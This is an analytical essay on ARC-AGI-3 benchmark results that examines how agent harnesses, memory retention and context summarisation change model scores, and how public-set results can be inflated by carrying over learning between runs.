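The perfect score in August shows that a result on the public set can mean little. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, announced that an agent using GPT-5.6 had completed all 183 levels. Agno, which published the article, explains in the small print that the agent used what it had learned in earlier runs of the same games. Researchers can prevent this by starting every game with an empty workspace, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) did.

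Astra's results are much stronger evidence, because the foundation ran the tests on games it keeps private. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels when it used the Provider Adapter at maximum reasoning effort. In late October, the news site EconoTimes (2026) still listed Astra's scores as 62.7% and 99.9%. thezvi's *AI #197* calls OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model, but a score of 99.9% leaves almost no room for improvement.

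### How much does a harness matter?

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% comes largely from memory. Both setups use the same model on the same games. Under the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. The best run with the adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

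Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". That was 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort with the standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

Bigio and Sanders had found the same effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. After every move, the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from only its past moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and summarized old history instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

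Symbolica's harness had dealt with a similar problem in March by having sub-agents return summaries instead of filling the main agent's context with grids. These later results support Symbolica's view that a model's score depends heavily on how the software around it manages information. They also make it less likely that hints about the games produced most of Symbolica's gain, since Bigio and Sanders nearly tripled a score with settings unrelated to games. But they tested another model, so this doesn't settle how much Symbolica's prompts contributed.

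In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet allows general settings that every customer can use but rules out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark". By this standard, the Agentica SDK could be acceptable because anyone can use it, but the agent Symbolica built with it for ARC-AGI-3 would not be. The foundation now reports scores with both of its own harnesses.

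More machinery doesn't always help. ARC Prize describes a prize-winning entry in the 2026 competition that had its best run with all the extra machinery switched off. The way the games are presented may also cause some of the difficulty. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the format doesn't hold models back, because Opus 4.6 played tr87 so well with the Duke harness. *DiG-bench* (2026) casts some doubt on this. It rewrote five public games as short strings of text instead of grids, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the semi-private set, cleared every level. The text versions weren't exact copies, and they imitated the easier public games, but a harness might raise a score a lot just by translating the grids into a better form.

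Model developers can also build a good harness into their own products. The foundation predicted in March that the best general ideas would move from independent harnesses into the AI labs' harnesses, and then into the models. OpenAI's API now has settings for carrying over reasoning and summarising old context. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol with those two settings scored slightly higher on the public games than Opus 4.6 had with Symbolica's agent, though under the more generous scoring rules.

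Symbolica's comparison with a model that had no tools and a poor memory therefore doesn't show what Agentica adds for a customer in late 2026. That customer would want to compare Agentica with the harness the model's provider already supplies, using the same model, tasks and budget. If the model is Astra, ARC-AGI-3 scores can no longer show much difference between the two, because the provider's harness already gets 99.9%. The benchmark could still show whether Agentica does the same work for less money.
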